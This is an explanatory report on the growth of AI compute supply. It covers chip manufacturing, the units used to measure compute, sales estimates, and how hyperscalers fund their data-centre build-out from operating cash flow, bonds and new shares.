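# What drives the growth of AI compute supply: investment, revenue and manufacturing automation

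## What is AI compute supply, and what are the three drivers of its growth?

AI compute is the processing capacity of the chips that train AI models and run them for users. Its supply consists of the chips running in powered data centres and the industrial capacity to make and house more. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined capacity of roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s, the processor AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates chip sales, ownership and use from company filings, analysts' reports and similar evidence.

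Three things can make this supply grow. Companies and investors can pay for compute before AI has earned the money. AI companies can spend revenue they have already received from customers. Automating factory and construction work can make each new unit of compute cheaper or quicker to build.

### From chip-making tool to data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design AI chips. Designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Most designers don't own a chip factory, or "fab", so they send their design files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's AI chips. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it relies on a separate supply chain.

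TSMC buys the machines in its fabs from toolmakers. The most complex of them uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on a chip. An EUV machine weighs 165 tons, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A leading-edge fab, including the building and tools, costs TSMC tens of billions of dollars. The machines print many chips at once on a silicon wafer, typically 300 mm across.

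The processor also needs fast memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor into one working chip in a step called advanced packaging. Memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to a May 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers spent about $53 billion on processors, packaging, memory and boards in 2025.

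Server makers such as Dell, Hewlett Packard and Supermicro then fit the chips into racks, along with thousands of cheaper parts for networking, power and cooling. The racks go into data centres, and the usual buyers are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre owners: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) finds that data centres absorb most of the industry's capital spending and make almost all of its AI revenue possible. Many AI labs, the companies that develop the leading models, are customers of data-centre owners. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little hardware and instead rent it from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes. The labs' customers pay by subscription or by the amount of text a model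 processes.

Ownership can be split further. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the deals behind Anthropic's expansion. A company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investment funds and banks, buys racks of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Other companies own the buildings. At one site, Lake Mariner, subsidiaries of the developer TeraWulf borrow money to build the halls. Another company, Fluidstack, rents the halls and supplies them to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Anthropic did not have to pay for the racks or buildings upfront, but it did have to promise payments that lenders found credible.

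Very few firms control the early steps of this chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored each step on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A single seller scores 10,000, and four equal sellers score 2,500. EUV machines score 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100, HBM 4,174 and cloud infrastructure 1,410. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The cloud score uses revenue from all cloud services, so it is only a rough guide to who owns AI chips. The firms with AI revenue mostly do not control the plants that would have to expand for supply to grow. For example, a lab can order more racks, but the memory maker decides whether to enlarge a memory fab.

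### H100-equivalents, gigawatts and dollars

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures compute in H100-equivalents, because chips differ too much in performance for a simple count to be a good measure. By late 2025, for example, Nvidia had supplied about half of all AI chips but over 66% of the computing capacity. The conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

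The H100-equivalent is based on chips' specification sheets, but real performance also depends on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips. Epoch AI has built a second index that takes these into account. An entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that, on this index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. The H100-equivalent may therefore be far off as a measure of how much work the world's chips can do for users.

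Gigawatts measure how much power the chips and their supporting equipment can draw. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, but Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Some of the extra power goes to other computer equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to the power of all the computer equipment, and average consumption is 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's data on large sites. A power figure without a label could refer to the chips, all the computer equipment, the whole site's capacity or its average consumption.

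Dollar figures per gigawatt vary with what they include and with the chip generation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the hardware of xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost about $7 billion for about 300 megawatts, or about $23 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's lenders committed $34.5 billion for a little over one gigawatt of TPU racks, not including the buildings. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information.

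OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity for three consecutive years, and Epoch AI has converted it into H100-equivalents, so OpenAI's fleet can be used to compare two of the units. The last column is calculated by division.

| End of year | Power capacity | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | about 0.5 million |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | about 0.6 million |
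| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | about 0.9 million |

Power rose between nine- and tenfold over the two years while computing capacity rose about 17-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt. A forecast in gigawatts will therefore understate growth if it is read as a forecast of compute. Chip spending follows power more closely than it follows compute. Epoch AI finds that watts per dollar of chip spending have stayed roughly flat, since compute per watt and compute per dollar have improved at about the same rate.

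### Stock and flow

The compute stock is all the AI compute in operation at a given moment. The compute flow is what a year adds to it. Chips also leave the stock when they fail or when their owners replace them, so:

stock at year's end = stock at year's start + additions − retirements

Suppose every chip is used for exactly four years. Additions are 1 million H100-equivalents in the first year and double every year until they reach 16 million in the fifth. After that they stay at 16 million a year.

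| Year | Added (millions) | Retired (millions) | Stock at year's end (millions) | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 114% |
| 5 | 16 | 1 | 30 | 100% |
| 6 | 16 | 2 | 44 | 47% |
| 7 | 16 | 4 | 56 | 27% |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 64 | 14% |
| 9 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 0% |

The stock of chips more than doubles after the annual flow has stopped growing, and it stops growing only when a whole year's output is needed to replace old chips. Retirements hardly matter during fast growth, because the chips that retire date from years when the flow was small. Epoch AI therefore does not subtract them, since the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever. This shortcut would fail if growth slowed for several years.

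Nobody knows well how long AI chips stay in service. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, but older chips go on to do other work.

A chip also joins the stock later than it appears in sales figures. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Sellers may also record a sale before the cloud company takes delivery. Epoch AI estimates that of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if the lag is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

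### Capital expenditure, operating cash flow and depreciation

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Operating cash flow is the cash that a company's business brings in during a period, before capex. When capex exceeds operating cash flow, a company has to cover the difference by drawing down savings or raising outside money. A June 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined cash capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

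Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years of its use. If a company pays $10 billion for servers and expects them to last five years, it records an expense of $2 billion each year. It pays the full $10 billion at the start, but its first-year profit falls by only $2 billion. So a company that is building quickly can report good profits while it runs short of cash. Assuming a longer life for its servers makes those reported profits higher.

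The cost of compute depends heavily on how long the computer equipment is assumed to last. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, counting both running costs and the yearly cost of the capital tied up in the site. That figure would be about $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

The same chip also shows up in several companies' accounts. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. That was a running cost for OpenAI and revenue for its suppliers, while the companies that bought the chips recorded the capex. Adding the labs' compute bills to the hyperscalers' capex would count much of the hardware twice.

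### The three drivers

Speculative capital is money committed to compute in expectation of AI revenue that has not yet been earned. It can come from lenders, shareholders or a company's other businesses, as when Alphabet builds AI data centres with profits from search advertising. Some writers use the term only for external finance, meaning debt, new shares, leases and credit from suppliers. This report also includes money from a company's other businesses, because it too is committed in the expectation that AI customers will pay later. The two sources differ in who bears the loss if those customers do not come, so the report refers to external finance separately where that difference matters.

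Reinvestment means spending already-earned AI revenue on more compute. AI revenue is what final customers pay for AI products, not counting payments between AI firms. If a customer pays OpenAI $20 and OpenAI pays $10 of it to a cloud company, AI revenue is $20, not $30.

These two sources of money differ in timing. Anthropic announced its $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, so the debt behind the plan is speculative capital. Anthropic will later make its lease payments partly from revenue, but those payments go to lenders for chips already in place and add no compute, so they are not reinvestment.

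AI revenue is harder to separate at the hyperscalers, which publish no formal split between AI and conventional cloud revenue, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out. Meta's revenue is also hard to classify because the company uses many of its AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. These chips help Meta earn advertising revenue, but no customer is buying an AI product.

Manufacturing automation is machines or AI systems doing work that people did in making chips, chip-making tools, data centres and power supply. It brings in no money, and somebody has to pay for the machines out of speculative capital or earned revenue. What it can change is the amount of compute that a given sum buys, and the lead time, which runs from the decision to build capacity to its first output. In simplified form, and as long as the factories have room for the orders:

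compute added = (speculative capital + reinvested revenue) × compute per dollar

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that speculative capital provides $75 billion in a year, reinvestment provides $25 billion, and buying and housing a million H100-equivalents costs $50 billion. The total of $100 billion then adds 2 million H100-equivalents. If reinvestment doubles to $50 billion, the total added rises to 2.5 million. It also rises to 2.5 million if reinvestment stays the same but automation cuts the cost per million to $40 billion. If both happen, the total is 3.125 million, which is 125,000 more than the two separate gains would give. The extra 125,000 depend on both changes, because automation also lets the additional $25 billion buy more. A shorter lead time lets chips start work sooner without changing how many the same money buys.

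Compute per dollar also improves for reasons that have little to do with automation. Nvidia's 2022 H100 cost six times as much as its 2016 P100 but delivered 17 times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI attributes recent gains in chip technology mainly to better chip architecture, denser transistors and arithmetic with fewer digits, so a fall in the price of compute does not by itself show that machines have replaced workers in the supply chain.

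## How fast has AI compute grown, and how much of the growth came from spending more?

The amount of AI compute that chip companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A little under 60% of that growth came from buyers spending more, and the rest came from chips that do more computation per dollar. For the largest AI supercomputers, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in compute between 2019 and early 2025. These figures all rest on estimates, because chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell or at what price.

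### The world total

The most complete public series is Epoch AI's chip sales data, which covers the main AI chips designed by Amazon, AMD, Huawei, Nvidia and Google (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). The table below adds up the quarterly estimates Epoch AI produced in January 2026.

| Period | Compute sold (million H100-equivalents) | Total sold since the start of 2022 (million) | Designers counted |
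|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Nvidia, and Google from October |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | Nvidia, Google |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 | All five |
| January–September 2025 | 9.7 | 16.5 | All five |

With the last quarter included, the total reached roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, so the year's sales were about 13 to 14 million. Epoch AI later estimated that new compute in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024 and that the stock tripled. The stock grew faster than new compute because it was still small at the start of 2025, only two years after sales took off.

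For most chips Epoch AI works backwards from money. In outline, the calculation is:

number of chips = revenue from a chip model ÷ price per chip

compute sold = number of chips × H100-equivalents per chip

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing, and press and analyst reports help divide it among chip models. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2025 Nvidia sold 541,000 B300s, then its newest chip, with a 90% range of 461,000 to 638,000. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, for a total of 1.37 million. At $43,000 each, the chips cost buyers $23.3 billion.

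The evidence for the other designers is weaker. Epoch AI bases its estimates for Google's TPUs on the accounts of Broadcom, the chip company that supplies them. It considers its Amazon numbers the least certain because they depend on indirect evidence and a few analysts' reports, with Amazon's known data centres setting a minimum. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, and it warns readers not to take the ranges too literally. For most of the 90% ranges, the top is about twice the bottom.

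A change in which designers the table covers can distort the growth rate, even though an error of the same proportion every year would not. Sales in the table rise 4.1-fold from 2023 to 2024, partly because Amazon, AMD and Huawei enter the data in 2024. Counting only Nvidia and Google in both years, the rise is 3.1-fold. Epoch AI estimates in its notes that the missing designers made up less than 10% of production in early 2024, and concludes that omitting them from earlier years hardly affects the trend. But in its own table those designers account for about 25% of compute in the first quarter of 2024, so the effect may be larger than Epoch AI suggests.

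Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate has also come down. In January 2026 it fitted a single trend to all quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. That range reflects how closely the quarters follow the trend line and excludes uncertainty in the sales estimates. In October 2026 it estimated growth separately for two periods and found roughly sixfold growth in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went on sale in volume after the release of ChatGPT, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 2.5-fold figure describes recent growth better because the 3.3-fold figure includes the 2023 surge, which has ended.

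Growth may have slowed further during the period since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Sales may only have dipped between chip generations, because Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026. Shipments can also change a lot from one quarter to the next. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is slightly more than all five designers together sold in the last quarter of 2024.

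A companion series estimates who owns the chips. Nvidia has said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the hyperscalers, then checks the result against their capital spending. It estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The ownership series divides up the sales estimates, so it isn't an independent check on the world total. It also assigns a significant minority of chips to unnamed "other" owners.

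### Dividing growth between spending and performance per dollar

Compute bought is spending times performance per dollar, and growth follows the same rule:

growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

If spending doubles and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, buyers get three times as much. Part of that increase depends on both changes together, so percentages do not divide it cleanly. Logarithms solve the problem by turning multiplication into addition:

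ln(compute growth) = ln(spending growth) + ln(performance-per-dollar growth)

spending's share = ln(spending growth) ÷ ln(compute growth)

In the example, spending's share is ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or 63%. The share is the same for any base of logarithm.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started operating between January 2019 and March 2025. Their computing performance, measured in 16-bit operations, grew 2.5-fold a year (90% range 2.4 to 2.7), and their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year (1.8 to 2.1). Higher spending accounts for 70% of the growth in performance on a log scale (ln 1.9 ÷ ln 2.5). Performance per dollar, which grew about 1.3-fold a year, accounts for the other 30%. Pairing opposite ends of the two ranges gives a spending share of 59% or 85%.

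Few owners publish what their supercomputers cost, so the researchers estimated most of the costs. They multiplied the price of the chips by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover networking, then took off 15% for bulk discounts. A $25,000 H100 becomes about $43,000 of installed hardware, not counting the building or electricity. The researchers expect 90% of these estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost. Being off by a factor of three would be serious for a single machine, but such errors matter less for the trend as long as they don't shift in one direction over time.

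Comparing only the first and last record holders is misleading. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had over 50 times the performance of Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019, at about 35 times the cost. Based on those two machines alone, spending would account for about 90% of the growth. But the government reportedly got close to half off the price of Summit's chips, which makes the later rise in cost look steeper than it was for ordinary buyers.

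The same paper also splits the growth into the number of chips and the performance of each chip. Both grew about 1.6-fold a year, so each accounts for roughly half of the growth. Spending accounts for a larger share than the number of chips does, because hardware cost per chip rose about 1.2-fold a year and the extra money paid for part of the improvement in each chip. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, likewise splits its projection into chip efficiency and chip production, so it doesn't separate price from spending either.

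Spending accounts for a smaller share of the growth in newer data. In the first nine months of 2025, compute sales were 2.96 times those of the same months in 2024, while their cost rose 1.84-fold, from $73 billion to $135 billion. This comparison leaves out Amazon's first-generation Trainium chips, for which Epoch AI has no price. The table also includes a rougher calculation for the whole period since 2024, based on hyperscalers' capital spending, which grew about 70% a year.

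| Data | Compute growth | Spending growth | Growth in performance per dollar | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading supercomputers, yearly, 2019 to March 2025 | 2.5× | 1.9× | 1.3× | 70% |
| All priced AI chips, January–September 2025 against 2024 | 2.96× | 1.84× | 1.61× | 56% |
| Nvidia chips only, same months | 2.86× | 1.82× | 1.58× | 57% |
| World sales, yearly, since 2024 | 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.5× | 58% |

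Epoch AI values Google's TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers, but Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. A shift towards TPUs would therefore look like an improvement in performance per dollar even if no chip had improved. The Nvidia row excludes Google and the others to check for this distortion, and the result is almost the same.

The timing of chip generations matters more. Epoch AI prices the H100 at $25,000 in every quarter from 2022 to 2025. Its replacement, the B200, costs $37,000 but does 2.5 times as many operations, so an H100-equivalent costs about $14,600. In this data, Nvidia's performance per dollar barely changes while the company sells one generation and jumps when the next arrives, as it did between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI puts the historical improvement at about 30% a year, close to the rate for the leading supercomputers. At that rate,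 with spending growing 70%, spending's share would be 67%. The apparent fall from 70% to under 60% may therefore mostly reflect which years the data covers.

Uncertainty about sales also affects the result. Spending is easier to estimate than compute because Nvidia publishes its revenue but not its prices. If spending grew 1.84-fold, it would account for 67% of the growth in compute if compute grew 2.5-fold, and 49% if compute grew 3.5-fold.

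The share of growth attributed to spending could depend heavily on how compute is measured. The B300 costs more than the B200 but is no faster at 8-bit operations in Epoch AI's figures, so it looks like a worse purchase when measured in H100-equivalents, which ignore its additional memory. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and spending growth of 70% would account for only about 35% of that increase. For peak computing capacity, however, spending accounts for more than half of the growth in the data from both periods.

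The calculation cannot separate speculative capital from reinvested revenue, because spending here includes both. Similarly, performance per dollar combines any savings from manufacturing automation with changes in sellers' profit margins. Spending and performance per dollar can also affect each other. For instance, a rush of orders may push up chip prices, which raises spending and lowers performance per dollar.

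### Why the largest clusters, the labs and the world grow at different rates

The series below all measure computing capacity, but they cover different sets of chips.

| Series | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips installed worldwide | since 2019 (older estimate) | 2.3× |
| Ten leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to March 2025 | 2.5× |
| World sales per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× |
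| World stock | 2025 | 3× |
| Largest single data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3× |
| OpenAI's compute | 2023 to 2025 | 4× |

A lab's compute can grow faster than the world total if the lab takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 4.4-fold in 2025, while the total compute that chip companies had sold roughly tripled, raising OpenAI's share from about 5.6% to about 8.5%. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of OpenAI's growth matched the growth of the world total, and about a quarter came from its larger share. OpenAI could rent chips that might otherwise have gone to other users, so its compute could grow 4.4-fold without chip factories expanding by the same factor.

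OpenAI's series is estimated from its power capacity, and the conversion assumes that its new chips each year resemble the mix that Nvidia sold, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If the power figures cover whole data centres and not just the computer equipment, OpenAI's compute was up to about 30% lower than the series shows. The series probably also leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which could add around 25%.

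The available evidence on Anthropic's compute conflicts. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts, over 70% of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported bill for cloud computing that year was only just over 40% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or a surge in spending late in the year might explain why the two percentages differ. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's compute is probably growing even faster than OpenAI's, but it has less evidence for Anthropic.

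The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre rises in jumps, when a company opens or enlarges a site. In Epoch AI's data, it went from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 in June. It has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a little faster than the world's stock of AI compute grew in 2025. This series is useful for judging how much compute a developer can bring together in one place, but it is a poor guide to total supply, because a company can concentrate chips at one site without anyone making more.

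The top-ten series follows 57 systems, so no single machine determines the result. But the dataset behind it covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its early years include many government machines. The leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year, faster than the combined rate of 2.5-fold, while the leading public ones grew 1.9-fold.

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown faster still, at 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes part of the difference to longer training runs, with the training time of the largest models growing by a factor of about 1.4 each year. The performance of the leading company-owned systems grew about threefold a year, measured at the highest speed their chips offered in any of the common number formats. Three times 1.4 is 4.2, so longer training accounts for the remaining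 difference without any additional chips.

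## Where does the money for chips and data centres come from?

Most of the money comes from cash the five hyperscalers earn from their existing businesses, such as advertising, online retail, software and cloud computing. In 2026 their capital expenditure nearly matched or exceeded their operating cash flow, and they have been selling bonds and new shares and signing long leases to keep building. AI labs and smaller cloud companies earn much less and rely far more on outside money.

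### What the hyperscalers spend

The five companies spent $1.1 trillion on capex over the past five years, according to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). Two forecasts imply that they spent about $440 billion in 2025. IEEE ComSoc (2025) expected capex to rise 36% to $600 billion in 2026, and S&P Global (2026) later expected it to rise more than 60%, to over $700 billion. KBRA's *AI Credit* puts 2024 capex at about $243 billion, but this includes Nvidia and Broadcom as well as the five. If the five-year total ends in 2025, that leaves about $420 billion for 2021 to 2023, or $140 billion a year.

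| Year | Capex of the five hyperscalers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | about $140 billion a year | what remains of the five-year total |
| 2024 | about $240 billion | includes Nvidia and Broadcom |
| 2025 | about $440 billion | implied by growth forecasts |
| 2026 | $772 billion | analysts' average forecast, November 2026 |
| 2027 | over $1 trillion | analysts' average forecast, November 2026 |

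The last two rows come from the rating agency Fitch, as cited in *KI-Anleihen*, a German overview of the AI bond market. Analysts kept raising their 2026 forecasts during the year, from an average of about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026).

After the October and November 2026 results, Amazon was planning to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet $200 billion, Microsoft $175 billion and Meta $150 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Oracle spent $55.7 billion in its financial year to May. The 2027 totals are analysts' estimates, not company budgets. ICICI Bank Research expects $1.07 trillion, according to NDTV Profit, and Bank of America expects $1.16 trillion. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3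 Trillion By 2027* gives a higher figure, partly because it also includes SpaceX.

IEEE ComSoc estimated that about 75% of the capex planned for 2026 was for AI servers, chips and data centres, though the companies do not consistently disclose the split. Some of the increase in capex covers higher prices rather than additional compute. Meta raised its 2026 budget in April partly because components had become more expensive, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*.

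*5.8万亿美元砸向AI！* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that S&P Global's December 2026 update puts the five companies' capex at $5.8 trillion for 2026 to 2030, up from $5.3 trillion in August. That averages $1.16 trillion a year, not much more than analysts expect for 2027 alone. ICICI's year-by-year forecast is similar, with capex growing by almost half in 2027, reaching $1.18 trillion in 2028 and then hardly rising. Forecasts several years ahead deserve little trust, though, since even the January forecast for 2026 now looks about $290 billion too low.

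### Whether operating cash flow still covers the spending

The hyperscalers used to have plenty of cash left after capex. According to ICICI, capex used a little over a third of their operating cash flow from 2018 to 2021 and 45% from 2022 to 2025. ICICI expects 90% in 2026 and 104% in 2027, which implies operating cash flow of about $810 billion and then $1.03 trillion. Cash flow is growing quickly, but analysts expected capex to rise by $1.57 for every additional dollar of cash flow between 2025 and 2027, according to a Reuters analysis in Khaleej Times.

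Epoch AI estimated when the two would cross. It took both figures from the companies' quarterly filings, fitted a constant growth rate to each from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, and extended the two lines. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, so the lines cross around the third quarter of 2026. The ratio of capex to cash flow rises by a factor of 1.70 ÷ 1.23, or about 1.38, each year, which gives:

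years until crossing = ln(1 ÷ current ratio) ÷ ln(1.38)

At these rates, a company that spends 45% of its operating cash flow on capex would reach 100% in about two and a half years.

The date depends on how Epoch AI fits the lines. Starting the cash-flow line at different points from early 2022 to mid-2023 puts the crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter. The method also assumes that the new data centres won't change how fast cash flow grows, although companies build them to earn more cash.

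The date when a company's capex overtakes its operating cash flow also depends on how capex is defined. Epoch AI counts cash payments for property and equipment but not new finance leases, under which a company takes on an asset now and pays for it over several years. Microsoft includes these leases in its capex figure, which was $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, more than its operating cash flow of $35.8 billion. Epoch AI's trend, which uses the narrower definition, doesn't have Microsoft's capex exceeding its operating cash flow until 2028.

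Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, so it turns negative when a company crosses. The companies differ widely:

| Company | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend | Recent free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | already crossed | −$23.7 billion, year to May 2026 |
| Amazon | around mid-2026 | $1.2 billion, year to March 2026 |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | $9.1 billion, July–September 2026 |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | positive in 2025 |
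| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | $18.6 billion, July–September 2026 |

A rough calculation suggests that the five companies together came close to spending more than their operating cash flow in the third quarter, but may not have done so. Alphabet and Microsoft had $27.7 billion left over between them, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, so Amazon, Oracle and Meta would have had to overspend by more than that. Amazon's operating cash flow was $148.5 billion in the year to March and growing 30% a year. At that rate, it would reach about $180 billion for 2026, which is $40 billion less than Amazon plans to spend, or a shortfall of $10 billion a quarter. Oracle's shortfall was running at about $6 billion a quarter. Meta would then have needed a shortfall of about $12 billion for the group's spending to exceed its cash flow.

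By late October, analysts expected the five companies' capex for financial years 2026 to 2028 to exceed their operating cash flow, according to the S&P Global update. After the autumn results, analysts added $189 billion to their capex forecasts for those years but only $102 billion to their cash-flow forecasts. S&P Global Ratings expects all six companies it follows to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. That forecast looks too pessimistic for Microsoft in 2026, given that the company had $18.6 billion left in a single quarter.

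In its earlier edition, S&P Global argued that the build-out did not yet have the weak financing of the dot-com boom, because companies were paying for it mainly with cash. Its December update still draws that contrast but adds that the shortfall is now adding to their net debt (what they owe minus the cash they hold). In August, analysts expected the five companies' combined net debt to be $141 billion in 2028, and by the December update they expected $285 billion.

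### Cash from advertising and retail

Operating cash flow comes from inside the company, but most of it is not AI revenue. Advertising made up $82 billion of Alphabet's $127.5 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its cloud revenue doubled in a year but was still only $30.7 billion, including conventional cloud services. Meta did not sell cloud computing when it raised its budget in April, so its data centres depended on money from advertisers. Profits from Amazon's shops are also internal money but not AI revenue.

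A company can speculate with its own profits for years before it borrows anything, so the crossing that Epoch AI describes does not show where speculative capital begins. AI revenue is still small compared with the spending. Microsoft said earlier in 2026 that its AI business had revenue of more than $37 billion a year, while its capex from July to September alone was $45.2 billion.

### Bonds and new shares

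A bond is a loan that many investors can share. The company receives the money at once, pays interest every year and repays the full amount on a fixed date. Buyers of an ordinary corporate bond have a claim on the whole company, so they do not depend on any particular data centre succeeding. In early November 2026, Meta sold bonds worth $25 billion and €9 billion. One Meta bond sold that month runs until 2056 and, according to Fitch, pays 2.2 percentage points more interest than US government debt. For each $1 billion borrowed, Meta pays $22 million a year more than the government would, and about $9 million a year more than on a similar bond it sold in April. Meta will probably have replaced any chips it buys with this money long before 2056, so it will have to repay the bond from whatever business it has by then.

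Fitch counts about $277 billion of bonds issued by the five hyperscalers in 2026 up to 11 November, compared with $108 billion in 2025 and less than $50 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. The data company LSEG counts more than $370 billion by 4 November, so the total depends on which bonds each source includes.

The share of capex that outside money pays for also depends on the method. Three calculations for 2026 give very different answers:

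- Capex minus operating cash flow: ICICI's forecasts leave no shortfall, so the share is zero.
- Capex minus cash flow after dividends: Moody's, another rating agency, expects capex of about $800 billion from the five and the AI cloud company CoreWeave. They generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. The shortfall is $156 billion, or about 20% of capex.
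- Bonds sold: Fitch's $277 billion equals 36% of its capex figure, close to Goldman Sachs's estimate of 35%.

The hyperscalers can borrow a third of what they spend even when their cash flow would cover it, because they also pay dividends, buy back shares, repay old debt and hold cash in reserve. Companies pool their money, so nobody can say whether a given bond paid for chips or for dividends. The first calculation is better for judging whether the companies could keep building without lenders, but the third is better for judging how much they borrow from the bond market.

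Lenders are charging hyperscalers more. According to Bank of America, the extra interest investors demand on hyperscalers' ten-year bonds rose by about 0.5 percentage points in 2026, compared with about 0.2 points for strong industrial companies outside AI. JPMorgan expects AI-related companies worldwide to sell about $450 billion of highly rated bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, but calls its estimate very tentative.

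ICICI warns that AI companies now compete with the US government for long-term loans, but the competition is probably weaker than it suggests. ICICI compares about $500 billion of AI debt with the $424 billion that the US Treasury borrowed in 2025 for terms of 20 to 30 years, net of repayments. Yet it classes only 23% of hyperscalers' bonds as very long-term. If that share held for all AI debt, the comparable figure would be about $115 billion.

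A company never has to repay money it raises by selling new shares, but its existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the business. Alphabet announced an $85 billion sale in mid-2026. It included a $10 billion placement with the investment company Berkshire Hathaway and mandatory convertible preferred shares, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Such preferred shares normally pay a fixed dividend for a few years and then turn into ordinary shares. Shareholders tend to dislike sales of new shares. Meta's share price, for example, fell 5% to 7% after a press report that it was considering one.

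### Data-centre leases

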